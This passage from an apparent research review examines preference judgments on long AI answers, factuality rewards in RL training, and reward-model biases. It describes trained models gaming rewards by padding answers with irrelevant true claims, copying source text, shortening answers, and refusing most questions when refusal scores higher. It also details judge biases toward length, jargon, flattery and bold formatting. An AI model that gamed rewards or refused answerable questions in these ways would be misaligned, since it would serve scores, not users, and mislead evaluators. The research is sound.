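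The topic-by-topic results also give little support to the readability explanation. If readability had decided the votes, you might expect the GLM-5 system to win by most on the topics where its report was easiest to read compared with its rival's. Zendel and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.27, p = 0.30). With 17 topics, however, a correlation must reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect. It could also miss a threshold effect, in which assessors found all the GPT-5.6 reports too dense and didn't care how dense each one was.

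The larger problem is that the comparison involves only two systems, and the GLM-5 report had the lower grade on every topic. Any other consistent difference between the systems, such as tone, structure or how they express uncertainty, could therefore explain the result equally well. The GLM-5 reports were also shorter, averaging 805 words against 951, although the difference in length didn't predict the size of the preference either (−0.15, p = 0.56). A better test would split the long sentences in the GPT-5.6 reports, leave everything else unchanged, and ask assessors to compare the two versions.

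### What assessors do before they vote

Assessors in the first batch compared the reports as wholes. Those in the second first used the source documents to list the facts that a good report should contain, and then compared the reports.

Making such a list could change what people reward. Someone who has written down ten important facts will notice when a report leaves out four of them. The expert in Xu and colleagues' study similarly noticed that two explanations of baldness had omitted genetics. An assessor without a list has less to check the report against and may rely more on how clear and convincing it seems. This would fit the results, since the system with better coverage did better once assessors had made their lists.

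But the topics changed along with the procedure, so the new questions may have suited the GPT-5.6 system better. The second batch also includes a broken report. On a question about the rules for using AI in hiring, the GLM-5 system had written a 922-word draft, and its reviewing step then prompted the model to add a citation to the opening sentence. The model returned only the corrected sentence, and the system submitted those 21 words as the whole report. It covered none of the listed points and lost all eight of its comparisons. If it had covered every point, as the GPT-5.6 report did, the GLM-5 system's average coverage in the second batch would have been 64.5% instead of 60.5%.

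Something probably changed between the batches, because a clear preference in one direction became a weaker preference in the other. To find out whether the procedure was responsible, TREC would need to have assessors judge the same reports using both procedures. The answer matters for training, since a reward model fitted to votes of the first kind might learn to reward clarity, while one fitted to the second kind would learn to reward coverage. Coverage scores are also biased towards length, because longer reports on a given topic tended to cover more of the listed points and the score doesn't penalise wordiness.

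### Do citations win votes?

In the first batch, the GPT-5.6 reports cited an average of 28.9 different sources, and the GLM-5 reports cited 16.6. Assessors preferred GLM-5, which cited fewer sources, but the two systems also differed in many other ways.

Ordinary users seem to like more citations. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes from a section of Chatbot Arena where every model could search the web. They added the number of citations to the Bradley–Terry model, just as style control adds length and formatting. The coefficient was 0.209, so a one-unit lead in citations would give an otherwise equal answer a 55% chance of winning. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334, which corresponds to 58%.

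The researchers then used a language model to check whether the citations supported the text. For about 800 conversations, the model split the answers into claims, read the web page cited for each one, and labelled the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficients for the number of supporting citations (0.29) and the number of irrelevant citations (0.27) were nearly the same. Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

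Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may sway users. That is plausible, because someone who doesn't open the links can't tell a supporting citation from an irrelevant one. But their analysis is correlational, and some of the apparent preference for irrelevant citations may be a preference for the claims they accompany. A claim can be true and useful even if the page cited for it is irrelevant, and an answer with more claims has more room for both supporting and irrelevant citations.

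Citing technical sites, community blogs or social media was also associated with slightly more wins, and citing Wikipedia with slightly fewer. The researchers read some of the losing answers and found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or not recent enough. In those cases, users may have been reacting to a poor choice of source.

Researchers seem less impressed by a large number of citations. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *SciArena*, a site where researchers ask questions about scientific literature and vote on the answers. Two models receive the same excerpts from papers, and each writes a cited answer in plain text. The site collected more than 20,000 votes in its first eight months.

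A later analysis separates the number of citations from their variety. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, used 12,249 SciArena comparisons and measured variety with this formula:

diversity = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of an answer's citations that go to one source, and the sum runs over all its sources. An answer that cites one paper four times scores 0, and an answer that cites four papers once each scores 2. Citing one of those four papers again lowers the score to 1.92, even though it adds a citation.

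After adjustment for length and the amount of unique content, an answer with a lead of one standard deviation in source diversity was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, while one with the same lead in number of citations was 3.5 points less likely to win. This suggests that researchers like a range of sources but are put off by repeated references to the same few. Both effects are small and may not be causal. Researchers and ordinary users on Search Arena seem to respond differently to the number of citations, but expertise may not be the reason, because the two groups also judged different questions and answers.

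Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in ResearchQA, a set of 169 comparisons by annotators with PhD-level training. The effects were larger (11.7 points for diversity and −6.5 for number), but the sample is tiny and every comparison involves the same two models. These annotators also marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, by 10.1 points per standard deviation. The four LLM judges did not clearly penalize these mismatches.

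The researchers also edited the reference lists of the ResearchQA answers and showed the edited answers to the LLM judges. Scrambling the words in the titles or changing the publication years made all four judges less likely to choose the edited answer, by 6 to 20 percentage points. Swapping the references' web addresses changed that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points, even though every link then led to the wrong page. The judges couldn't open the links, so they could react only to how the references looked. Repeating the test with people who don't click on links could show whether they react the same way.

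### Which draft do readers prefer without citations?

Jiang, Ramos and colleagues (2026) removed the citations when they tested *FrankenReport*, a system that writes each section of a report in up to three stages. The first draft relies mainly on the model's training, the second is written after one round of searching, and the third after a longer investigation. A hundred American participants with university degrees rated all three drafts of each section from 1 to 5, in random order.

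The third draft most often received the top rating, regardless of how familiar the participants were with the topic. This could be a preference for length, since its sections averaged about 1,000 tokens and those in the other two drafts fewer than 500. But an automatic fact-checker also found support for 75% of the third draft's claims, compared with 60% for the first draft, and the third draft scored higher on organisation and informativeness. The participants may have been responding to any of these differences.

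Participants didn't always prefer the longest draft. Predicting the majority's choice for everyone identified a participant's favourite of the three drafts 41% of the time. Jiang and colleagues also had a language model summarise each participant's tastes from their earlier choices and their explanations of their highest and lowest ratings. Given this summary and all three drafts, GPT-5.1 identified the favourite 68% of the time. Some of that improvement must come from reading the drafts, which the majority prediction ignored. Without a test of GPT-5.1 with the drafts alone, we can't tell how much the participants' explanations added.

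## What happens to an answer when the reward counts facts?

Readers seem to care about good organization, clear prose and a direct answer, but fact-checking programs don't measure any of these. This becomes a problem when developers train a model on a *factuality reward*, a score that such a program computes from the number or share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. Models trained this way make fewer false statements in their developers' own tests. But depending on the formula, they may also write shorter answers, pad them with trivial facts or go off topic.

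### Why the order of the sentences hardly matters

If a reward depends only on claim counts, the orderly and the jumbled leaf answers get the same score. An answer also scores the same whether its main point comes first or in the last paragraph, and a clumsy sentence counts as much as a clear one that states the same fact.

A reward that ignores the order of sentences doesn't teach a model to jumble them. Most of the teams discussed below trained their models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model writes several answers to one prompt and the algorithm makes each answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. Two answers that differ only in order get the same reward, so training favours neither. A model that already writes orderly explanations may therefore keep doing so. But if a change such as switching to strings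 of separate facts raises the reward and spoils the order, the reward does nothing to prevent it.

Shuffling can change the counts when a sentence depends on its neighbours. *VERISCORE* (2024), the paper that introduced the fact-checking tool, describes a program that extracts claims from one sentence at a time, reading up to three sentences before it and one after it to work out what its pronouns refer to. If shuffling a biography of Marie Curie put "She won two Nobel Prizes" after a sentence about her daughter Irène, the program might extract the false claim that Irène won two. No pronoun in the leaf answer refers to another sentence, so shuffling it would probably not change the counts.

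Putting true statements in the wrong order can also mislead readers. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025), Zheng, Lapata and Pan tested this with 1,303 summaries of television episodes and passages from books. They had GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events and retell them in a different order as a smooth story. In one summary, a man's violence leads to a break-up, and the woman then goes out with someone else. The retold version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

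The researchers then measured how often an evaluator scores an accurate summary above a misleading one, where guessing would give 50%. FActScore, which checks each claim separately, achieved 50.5%. GPT-4o-mini reached only 64% even when it compared each whole summary with the source. The misleading stories read smoothly, so the experiment tests for false chronology rather than jumbled prose. But it confirms that scoring claims separately can miss what their order implies.

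### Saying less

The easiest way to raise precision is to leave out the doubtful claims. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and 12 are true, for a precision of 0.6. If the model keeps only its five highest-confidence claims, and all five are true, precision rises to 1, but the reader loses seven true facts.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, observed an extreme case. They gave models a question with retrieved passages and rewarded them for the share of their sentences that the passages supported. During training, the score of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, rose from 87.1 to 98.9, while its average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The share of expected facts that appeared in its answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. Copied text grew from 39% of its words to 73%, because a sentence taken from a passage almost always counts as supported.

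Two common remedies fixed this problem but made the model decline to answer more questions. A KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the trained model moves away from the original, held copying at its old level, but the share of questions the model declined rose from 6% to 15%. With a penalty on copying, the model declined 64.5% of questions.

Some rewards make refusal the best strategy on harder questions. KnowRL, a method for short factual questions, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If *p* is the chance of being right, an attempt earns 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 points on average. That is more than 1 only if *p* is above two thirds, so the model earns more by refusing when *p* is lower.

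Amatya and colleagues retrained KnowRL and four other methods. They found that refusals stayed near 0.2% in a run with the developers' full recipe but reached at least 97% in four other runs. They also tested the developers' released model on 500 questions. It declined 10% of them before training and 93% after, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because that measure leaves out refusals.

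### Adding facts that don't help

A *filler claim* is true but does not help answer the question. Amatya and colleagues describe a model that was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil. Those claims are true, so the answer scored 0.93 on the precision part of its reward, where the maximum is just under 1. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the same model also drifted to another subject and filled its answer with facts about the singer Kiri Te Kanawa.

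Repetition can also raise the score. In another biography, VeriScore counted two nearly identical statements that a woman was a community leader as separate supported claims. It also counted bare song titles from a list as claims.

Filler raises an answer's precision as well as its fact count. An answer with six true claims and four false ones has a precision of 0.6. Adding ten true platitudes raises this to 16/20, or 0.8, without correcting any errors. A model rewarded for precision can therefore raise its score either by making fewer doubtful claims or by adding safe ones.

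### A reward with three parts

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward to prevent these shortcuts. They work mainly at Meta and first released the paper in 2025. Their reward is:

R = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*J*

*F* is the number of supported claims, *T* is the total number of claims, and log is the natural logarithm. *J* is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the model before training, and 0 otherwise. λ is the weight on detail, and μ is the weight on the judge's verdict. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

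The first part of the reward is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which lowers the score of very short answers. A single true claim earns 1/2, while ten true claims earn 10/11. The second part uses a logarithm to reward detail, so each extra supported claim adds less than the one before. Going from 5 supported claims to 10 adds 0.61 to the logarithm, while going from 35 to 40 adds only 0.13. The third part is meant to catch answers that are accurate and detailed but useless. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was correctly called him an immigration attorney, then recited facts about immigration law.

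Computing such a reward takes a lot of computation. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), a project to speed up these checks, an average 14-sentence answer contains 23 claims, and checking them takes about 60 model calls and web searches and around 100 seconds. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut the time to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, which is fast enough to check every answer during training.

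The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, first on examples of factual reasoning and then with the reward. The table shows average results on six sets of factual questions. To get the win rates, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
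| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, light detail weight | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, heavy detail weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

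The model trained with the reward for precision and detail had the best precision and the worst win rate. It made 63% more supported claims than the original model, but the researchers found that its answers included general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Replacing the detail term with the judge term raised the win rate by 17.5 points, but lowered precision by 6.4 points and removed about nine supported claims per answer, many of which may have been filler.

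Training on precision alone did not shorten the answers in this experiment. Supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, although the researchers warn that a reward for precision leads to less detail. The +1 in the denominator may have helped, but it has little effect on answers with dozens of claims. Filler is a likelier explanation because it raises both precision and the number of supported claims. Answers did lose detail in the earlier training stage, when the researchers used the most precise of ten answers as each example to imitate. They averaged 17.5 supported claims after that stage.

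Two models can also have similar counts of facts but differ greatly in quality. The researchers trained another version with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. They chose pairs in which the answers were similar in length but far apart in precision. The DPO model's precision was 67.8%, almost the same as the 68.1% of the model trained on precision and the judge, and it made 25.7 supported claims compared with 29.0. But its win rate was 37.8%, compared with 54.4%.

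All these win rates come from a language model's judgments. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did no human evaluation because of its cost, so we don't know whether people would prefer the same answers. LLM judges have biases, and in LFQA-HP-1M GPT-4o chose longer answers more often than people did. A preference for length alone can't explain this table, though, because the model with the lowest win rate produced more supported claims than all but one of the others. The trained model also didn't just learn GPT-4o's preferences, since a different judge, Llama-3.1-8B, supplied the verdicts during training.

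The model won 54.4% of comparisons on average, but the rate varied widely across the six question sets. It was 65% on one set, 60% on biographies, and between 47% and 53% on the other four. For most kinds of question, the judge term seems to have kept quality from falling without raising it much.

### How the detail weight can reward padding

A small example shows why the heavy detail weight brought the problem back. Suppose answer A makes eight relevant, true claims about why leaves change colour, and the judge prefers it to the original model's answer. Answer B makes the same eight claims and adds twelve true ones about maple syrup, and the judge prefers the original model's answer to it. With μ at 0.1, the rewards are:

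- **A:** 8/9 + λ log 9 + 0.1
- **B:** 20/21 + λ log 21

| Detail weight λ | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.989 | 0.952 |
| 0.01 | 1.011 | 0.983 |
| 0.1 | 1.209 | 1.257 |

A wins at the two lower weights and B wins at the highest. The order changes at a λ of about 0.043, where the extra credit for B's twelve claims equals A's advantage from the judge. Without the judge term, B, the answer with the maple syrup, would win at every weight. It would win even at zero, where only precision counts, because 20/21 is greater than 8/9.

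The judge compares each answer with the original model's, not with the policy's other answers. If B were padded but still better than the original model's answer, it would earn the same 0.1 as A, and B would win even with λ at zero. This term therefore becomes less useful as the policy improves, because once nearly all the policy's answers beat the original model's, nearly all get the bonus, however much filler they contain.

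The judge term is also the only part of the reward that could respond to jumbled sentences. It gives a single verdict on general quality and relevance, without scoring coherence or prose style separately. If shuffling answer A's sentences made the judge prefer the original model's answer, A would lose 0.1. Getting one of its eight claims wrong would lower the reward slightly more, by 0.11, the difference between 8/9 and 7/9. If the judge still preferred the shuffled version to the original model's answer, A would lose nothing. Rewards that score structure directly can avoid this problem, but the three-part reward does not score structure directly.

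### Retraining five methods

It is hard to compare factuality methods because their developers use different models, questions and judges. Amatya and colleagues therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of five methods and tested the results on the same questions. FactGRPO is their name for the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. These are the results for about 490 biographies:

| Method | Claims per answer | Supported | Supported and relevant | Precision |
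|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.6 | 12.0 | 10.6 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 10.0 | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 37.4% |

None of the methods improved substantially on the original model. FAITH had the highest precision, but its average biography was three words long because it learned from questions with very short answers. After the researchers removed irrelevant claims, FactGRPO had a small but statistically significant advantage on the combined measure of precision and recall (0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1). The advantage was no longer significant when they raised the target number of claims from 20 to 23.

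Amatya and colleagues provide only weak evidence against the original FactGRPO result. They trained it for 400 steps, about 11% of the published amount, and used LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added parameters instead of the model's own. When they tried to reproduce the published experiment, the average reward hardly changed during training, and precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21.2 in the original paper. Because the model barely learned to raise its reward, this run can't show what happens to answers when a model does learn to. They also gave the other methods smaller training budgets than in the original papers, and trained each only once.

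The same limits apply to their test of the judge term. Adding it made no measurable difference, whereas Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had found a gain of 10.9 points in win rate. In the retrained version, the judge preferred the new answer about a third of the time, so the term added only about 0.03 to the average reward. There may have been too little training for the term to have an effect.

### Did training cause the filler?

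Amatya and colleagues found filler claims in about two fifths of the long answers from every method except FAITH, which produced almost no text. Among FactGRPO's biographies, those with more filler also earned higher rewards, as expected from the formula. They conclude that the model can exploit the reward by adding filler.

The formula clearly allows filler, but their data don't show that training made it more common. Removing irrelevant claims reduces the number of supported claims in biographies by 12% for the original model and 11% for FactGRPO. On a second set of more varied questions, the reductions are 20% and 25%. So the original model was already writing a lot of filler. The ablation by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues is better evidence that training can increase filler, because their policy did learn to raise its reward and its win rate fell.

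The amount of filler is also uncertain. A language model decided which claims were relevant, and two of the researchers checked a sample. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 99% of the claims the model had called relevant but only 55% of those it had called irrelevant, so many of the claims counted as filler may have been relevant.

Training with FactAlign may also make prose denser. Its reward combines precision with progress towards a target of 100 supported claims. When Amatya and colleagues used it to train a smaller model, the average answer shrank from 705 words to 593, while the number of claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0. Some of this was an improvement, since the share of answers that repeated a sentence at least three times fell from 33% to 19%. But denser text can be harder to read, and neither precision nor the number of claims measures readability.

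### FLAME and the cost in helpfulness

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) claimed in *FLAME* that a model could become more accurate without becoming less helpful. They observed that standard training rewards often favour long, detailed answers, which give a model more opportunities to make things up. They had a language model identify the instructions that needed a factual answer. For those instructions, they added training pairs in which the better answer had a higher percentage of correct facts. For creative requests, such as a story about a pig that goes to the moon, they used only the ordinary pairs.

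FLAME also discarded a factual pair if its two answers differed too much in how well they followed the instruction, to guard against answers that are accurate but unhelpful. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, FLAME scored 5.6 points higher than standard training on biography accuracy. It also had a 51.2% win rate against the standard model on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions on which an LLM judge compares answers.

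Amatya and colleagues rebuilt this experiment with the same model. FLAME was again more accurate, by 2.6 points, but its win rate was only 37.7%, which is far too low to be sampling error with 805 comparisons. The difference from the published figure could still come from the reconstruction. Amatya and colleagues trained the model only once, and they had to replace the reward models, which Lin and colleagues had not released, and the original judge, which was no longer available.

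The results also suggest that the factuality reward may not have caused most of the loss, because FLAME was already behind before any training on factuality pairs. In an earlier stage, the model is trained to imitate sample answers. For factual questions, these answers come from its own untuned version instead of from people, so that it isn't trained to state facts it hadn't already learned. After this stage, its win rate on the same test was 19.3%, compared with 26.1% for the standard model at the same point.

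### One point only if nothing is wrong

A different design gives no credit for individual facts. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare a whole answer with documents from the web. The reward is 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. Adding platitudes therefore doesn't change the reward, whether the answer is correct or contains a mistake.

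The rule favors short answers. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with five claims has a 77% chance of containing no errors, while one with twenty has a 36% chance. An answer that says "I don't know" also earns the full reward. The researchers relied on a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the original model. When the penalty was too weak, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers.

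With a stronger penalty, the model left out false claims far more often than true ones. In biographies by Qwen3-8B, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model's AlpacaEval win rate against the benchmark's fixed answers was 54.7% before training and 53.9% after. When the reward was instead the share of supported claims, the win rate fell to 42.2%.

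That comparison favours the binary reward for two reasons. The researchers describe the alternative as a VeriScore reward and mention no judge term, so the alternative is closer to the precision-only version in the ablation than to the full three-part reward. They also stopped training if a model lost more than 10% on any of ten general tests, including AlpacaEval, so AlpacaEval is not an entirely independent check on whether the binary reward preserved quality.

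A reward of 1 or 0 did not by itself preserve the quality of the answers. Quality also fell when the researchers gave 1 to any answer with support for more than half of its claims. When they rewarded the share of claims that no document contradicted, the policy produced less relevant facts. Judging the whole answer at once seems to matter as much as the all-or-nothing score.

An independent test found that the benefit depends on the model. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with the binary reward and with a VeriScore reward, as baselines for their own method. They scored the models on a measure combining precision with the number of supported claims. The binary reward raised Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5 to 68.1 but left Qwen3-8B almost unchanged (65.6 and 65.8) and slightly lowered Qwen3-4B. The VeriScore reward gave similar results on all four models.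 An unchanged score on this measure can hide a gain in precision if a model's answers also contain fewer supported claims. Researchers also have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method.

### Deciding in advance which facts count

A reward can discourage filler by crediting only the facts on a checklist. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, had the original model answer each training question eight times. They extracted the claims, checked them against Wikipedia, and removed duplicates and unimportant items. The remaining claims formed a checklist of true facts that the model already knew. During training, one part of the reward was the share of this list that the answer stated correctly. Other facts, even true ones, added nothing to that part of the reward.

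Another part of the reward estimated how likely each claim was to be true. When the researchers used only this part to score facts, precision on one set of questions rose from 0.44 to 0.72, but recall fell from 0.66 to 0.37. The trained model's answers beat the original model's in 37% of comparisons on a second set and 15% on a third. With the checklist included, the win rates on those two sets were 95% and 66%.

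The original model was easy to beat because it had not yet learned to act as an assistant and was only following ten examples. But the method also worked on a version that had already learned this, and the trained model won 98% of comparisons on one set and 67% on the other. LLMs also judged these comparisons, and the example answer that Li, Wang and colleagues analysed was much longer after training, so a preference for length could explain part of the result.

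This reward included a small term from a model of human preferences, which the researchers added to keep the answers readable. They left it out when training the assistant version, relying on a KL penalty and a length penalty, and the win rates were still high. We therefore can't tell from their results how much the preference term helped keep the answers readable.

### Crediting one sentence at a time

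Pham and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to copy or to write less by scoring each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if the model did not copy it, the retrieved passages support it, and it adds something the question does not already imply. "The song was released" would earn no credit in an answer to a question about a song. The training algorithm compares each sentence with all the other sentences the model wrote for that question, so an empty sentence gains nothing from being part of a good answer.

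They tested this on four models and five sets of questions. In the median case, the unsupported share of the sentences the model wrote itself fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Two LLM judges rated the answers about as good as those from before training, with win rates of 51.0% and 49.1%.

Scoring sentences separately could still harm coherence. A sentence that only introduces the next point, or explains how two facts fit together, may contain nothing for the passages to support. VeriScore would ignore it because it contains no checkable claim, but this method would give it no credit, making the model less likely to write such sentences. Pham and colleagues did not measure whether their models wrote fewer linking sentences.

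People compared some of the answers without knowing which model had written them. In 75 pairs, they preferred the trained model's answer 22 times and the original model's 12 times, and had no preference in the rest. A difference that small could be chance. The evidence that people prefer the trained model's answers is slightly stronger in the comparison with a model trained on the share of supported sentences with a KL penalty, where they preferred the new method's answer 28 times and the other model's 14 times.

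## How well do reward models trained on preferences judge long text?

A reward model trained on people's choices could measure order, clarity and relevance, which fact counts leave out. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, such models often picked the best of several long answers, but some favoured padding and vague prose that people disliked.

### Picking the best of four long answers

Huang, He and colleagues (2026) built *Long-form RewardBench* because earlier tests of reward models mostly used answers of no more than a few hundred words. Its five tasks are answering questions from Quora, writing from retrieved documents, chat, writing articles and stories, and mathematical reasoning. The preferred answers average about 1,000 tokens for writing from retrieved documents, 2,800 for articles and stories, and 6,200 for mathematical reasoning.

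More than 15 language models wrote the answers. In mathematics, each pair has a correct solution, which counts as the preferred answer, and an incorrect one. For the other four tasks, GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each prompt and scored every answer against them. The researchers then picked one answer at random as the preferred one, added three that had scored lower, and kept the set only if Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the preferred answer clearly better than all three. A reward model gets credit only if it ranks the preferred answer first, so guessing would score 25%, or 50% on the mathematics pairs.

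Huang and colleagues report no human labelling at any stage. Outside mathematics, the benchmark therefore measures agreement with two language models. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Type | Overall | Quora | Retrieved documents | Chat | Writing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (3B) | Reward model | 74.9 | 87.5 | 57.3 | 72.8 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
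| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 74.6 | 58.0 | 70.6 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 74.4 | 57.1 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM | Reward model | 74.4 | 59.7 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 81.6 | 72.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLM judge | 73.6 | 58.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 | 72.2 | 90.2 |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 60.9 | 46.5 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 56.9 | 73.1 |

The top few models are too close to separate, and the small Skywork model leads only because of its unusual score on the Quora questions. The last row shows GPT-4o, which supplied the scores behind the labels. When it read all four answers and picked the best, its choice matched the label only 47% to 60% of the time on the open-ended tasks. Scoring against criteria and choosing overall evidently give different results, even with the same model. A low score on this benchmark may therefore mean that a reward model disagrees with the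 labelling method, and people might sometimes agree with the reward model.

Length could also help a reward model get the labels right. The preferred answers were about a third longer than the rejected ones for chat and writing, and about 50% longer for retrieved documents. Huang and colleagues point out that longer answers often contain more useful information, but they don't report how well always picking the longest answer would do.

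The paper concludes that reward models lag on long text, but its own figures give this little support. The 22 models it lists score on average only 1.5 points lower on long text than on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark with shorter answers. The prompts also differ, so the comparison can't show whether length itself raises or lowers scores.

A bigger practical problem is that LLM judges can be much less accurate when they score each answer separately, as they often must during training. GPT-4.1's accuracy falls from 74.6% to 53.1%. Huang and colleagues attribute such drops to judges often giving answers of similar quality the same score, which counts as a failure. Reward models rarely produce ties because their scores are continuous.

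### Where errors escape notice

For a second test, Gemini 2.5 answered 100 of the prompts at eight lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues made 7,200 pairs from these answers. Each pair has two copies of the same answer, one with false or harmful statements inserted and one with similar but true or harmless statements in the same places. A good judge should prefer the second copy. The researchers tested only GPT-4o and an older Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters.

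GPT-4o did best on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally got worse as they grew longer. The researchers inserted one error for every 1,000 tokens, so sparser errors can't explain the decline. GPT-4o also missed more errors in the middle of an answer than at either end. Length affected the Skywork model less, but it caught errors most reliably near the end. Huang and colleagues suspect that this comes from training on pairs that share a prompt and differ only in what follows it, which could teach a reward model to focus on the later part of its input.

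If other reward models have the same weakness, a policy would lose less reward for a mistake in the introduction of a text than for the same mistake in the conclusion, even though readers may well care more about the introduction.

Training on longer examples might help some types of model. Huang and colleagues trained new models on pairs sorted into four length groups. The reward models did about equally well whichever group they learned from, but LLM judges tended to do better after training on longer answers.

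The inserted errors concern facts and safety, so a reward model could detect all of them but not bad organisation. Neither test shows whether it would score the orderly leaf answer above the jumbled one.

### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested what reward models respond to, using their pairs of rewritten answers in which one version exaggerates a single feature: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily). They report *skew*, the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the exaggerated version, and *miscalibration*, the share in which a model's choice differs from the majority choice of three people.

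A reward model can have the same skew as people and still be badly miscalibrated. Suppose people prefer the flattering version in the first 50 of 100 pairs, and the model scores it higher only in the other 50. Both have a skew of 50%, but their choices differ on every pair.

The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork collection of preferences. The models chose the lengthened answer 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. The models chose the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They also chose about 61% of the vague answers, which list many aspects of a topic without explaining any of them. In both the jargon and vagueness comparisons, the models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. Three of the researchers made the human judgments of vagueness, because the questions required knowledge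 of language-processing research.

People disliked jargon, but the reward models failed to learn this aversion and were close to indifferent, with a skew of 47.5%. On length, the models leaned in the opposite direction from people.

On structure, however, the reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. On sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but the three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

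### Copied, exaggerated or not shared

Reward models seem to have learned their preference for structure from people. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used a list, annotators preferred that answer 65.5% of the time. A reward model that learns from such data to score lists higher is working as its developers intended, but this doesn't show whether the lists help readers.

Length is harder to classify. Arena voters tend to choose longer answers, but people usually preferred the shorter version in these rewritten pairs, where the extra length adds much less information. A reward model trained on ordinary votes may therefore have learned a real pattern in people's choices and applied it to pairs where that pattern doesn't hold.

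Bold type is the best candidate for a human preference that model judges exaggerate. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared how often preferred and rejected answers used different kinds of formatting. In about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of preferred answers contained bold type, compared with 4.5% of rejected ones. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. Lists appeared in 38.8% of the answers human voters preferred and 31.7% of those they rejected, compared with 61.7% and 50.0% for GPT-4. The two sets contain answers from different models, and better models may use more formatting, so these gaps could overstate how much both human voters and GPT-4 favor it.

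Zhang and colleagues then made 200 pairs for each kind of formatting, in which one version had the formatting and the other had the same answer without it. The table shows how often each judge preferred the formatted version, in per cent, with ties counted as half:

| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| Skywork-Critic (8B) | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 75.0 |
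| ArmoRM (8B) | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| FsfairX (8B) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias (8B) | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 62.0 |

All five reward models score bold text higher, but they differ on emojis and links. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities before combining them, is close to neutral on lists and emojis but still scores bold text higher almost every time. Developers trained OffsetBias from FsfairX to remove other biases, but its preference for lists is stronger than FsfairX's.

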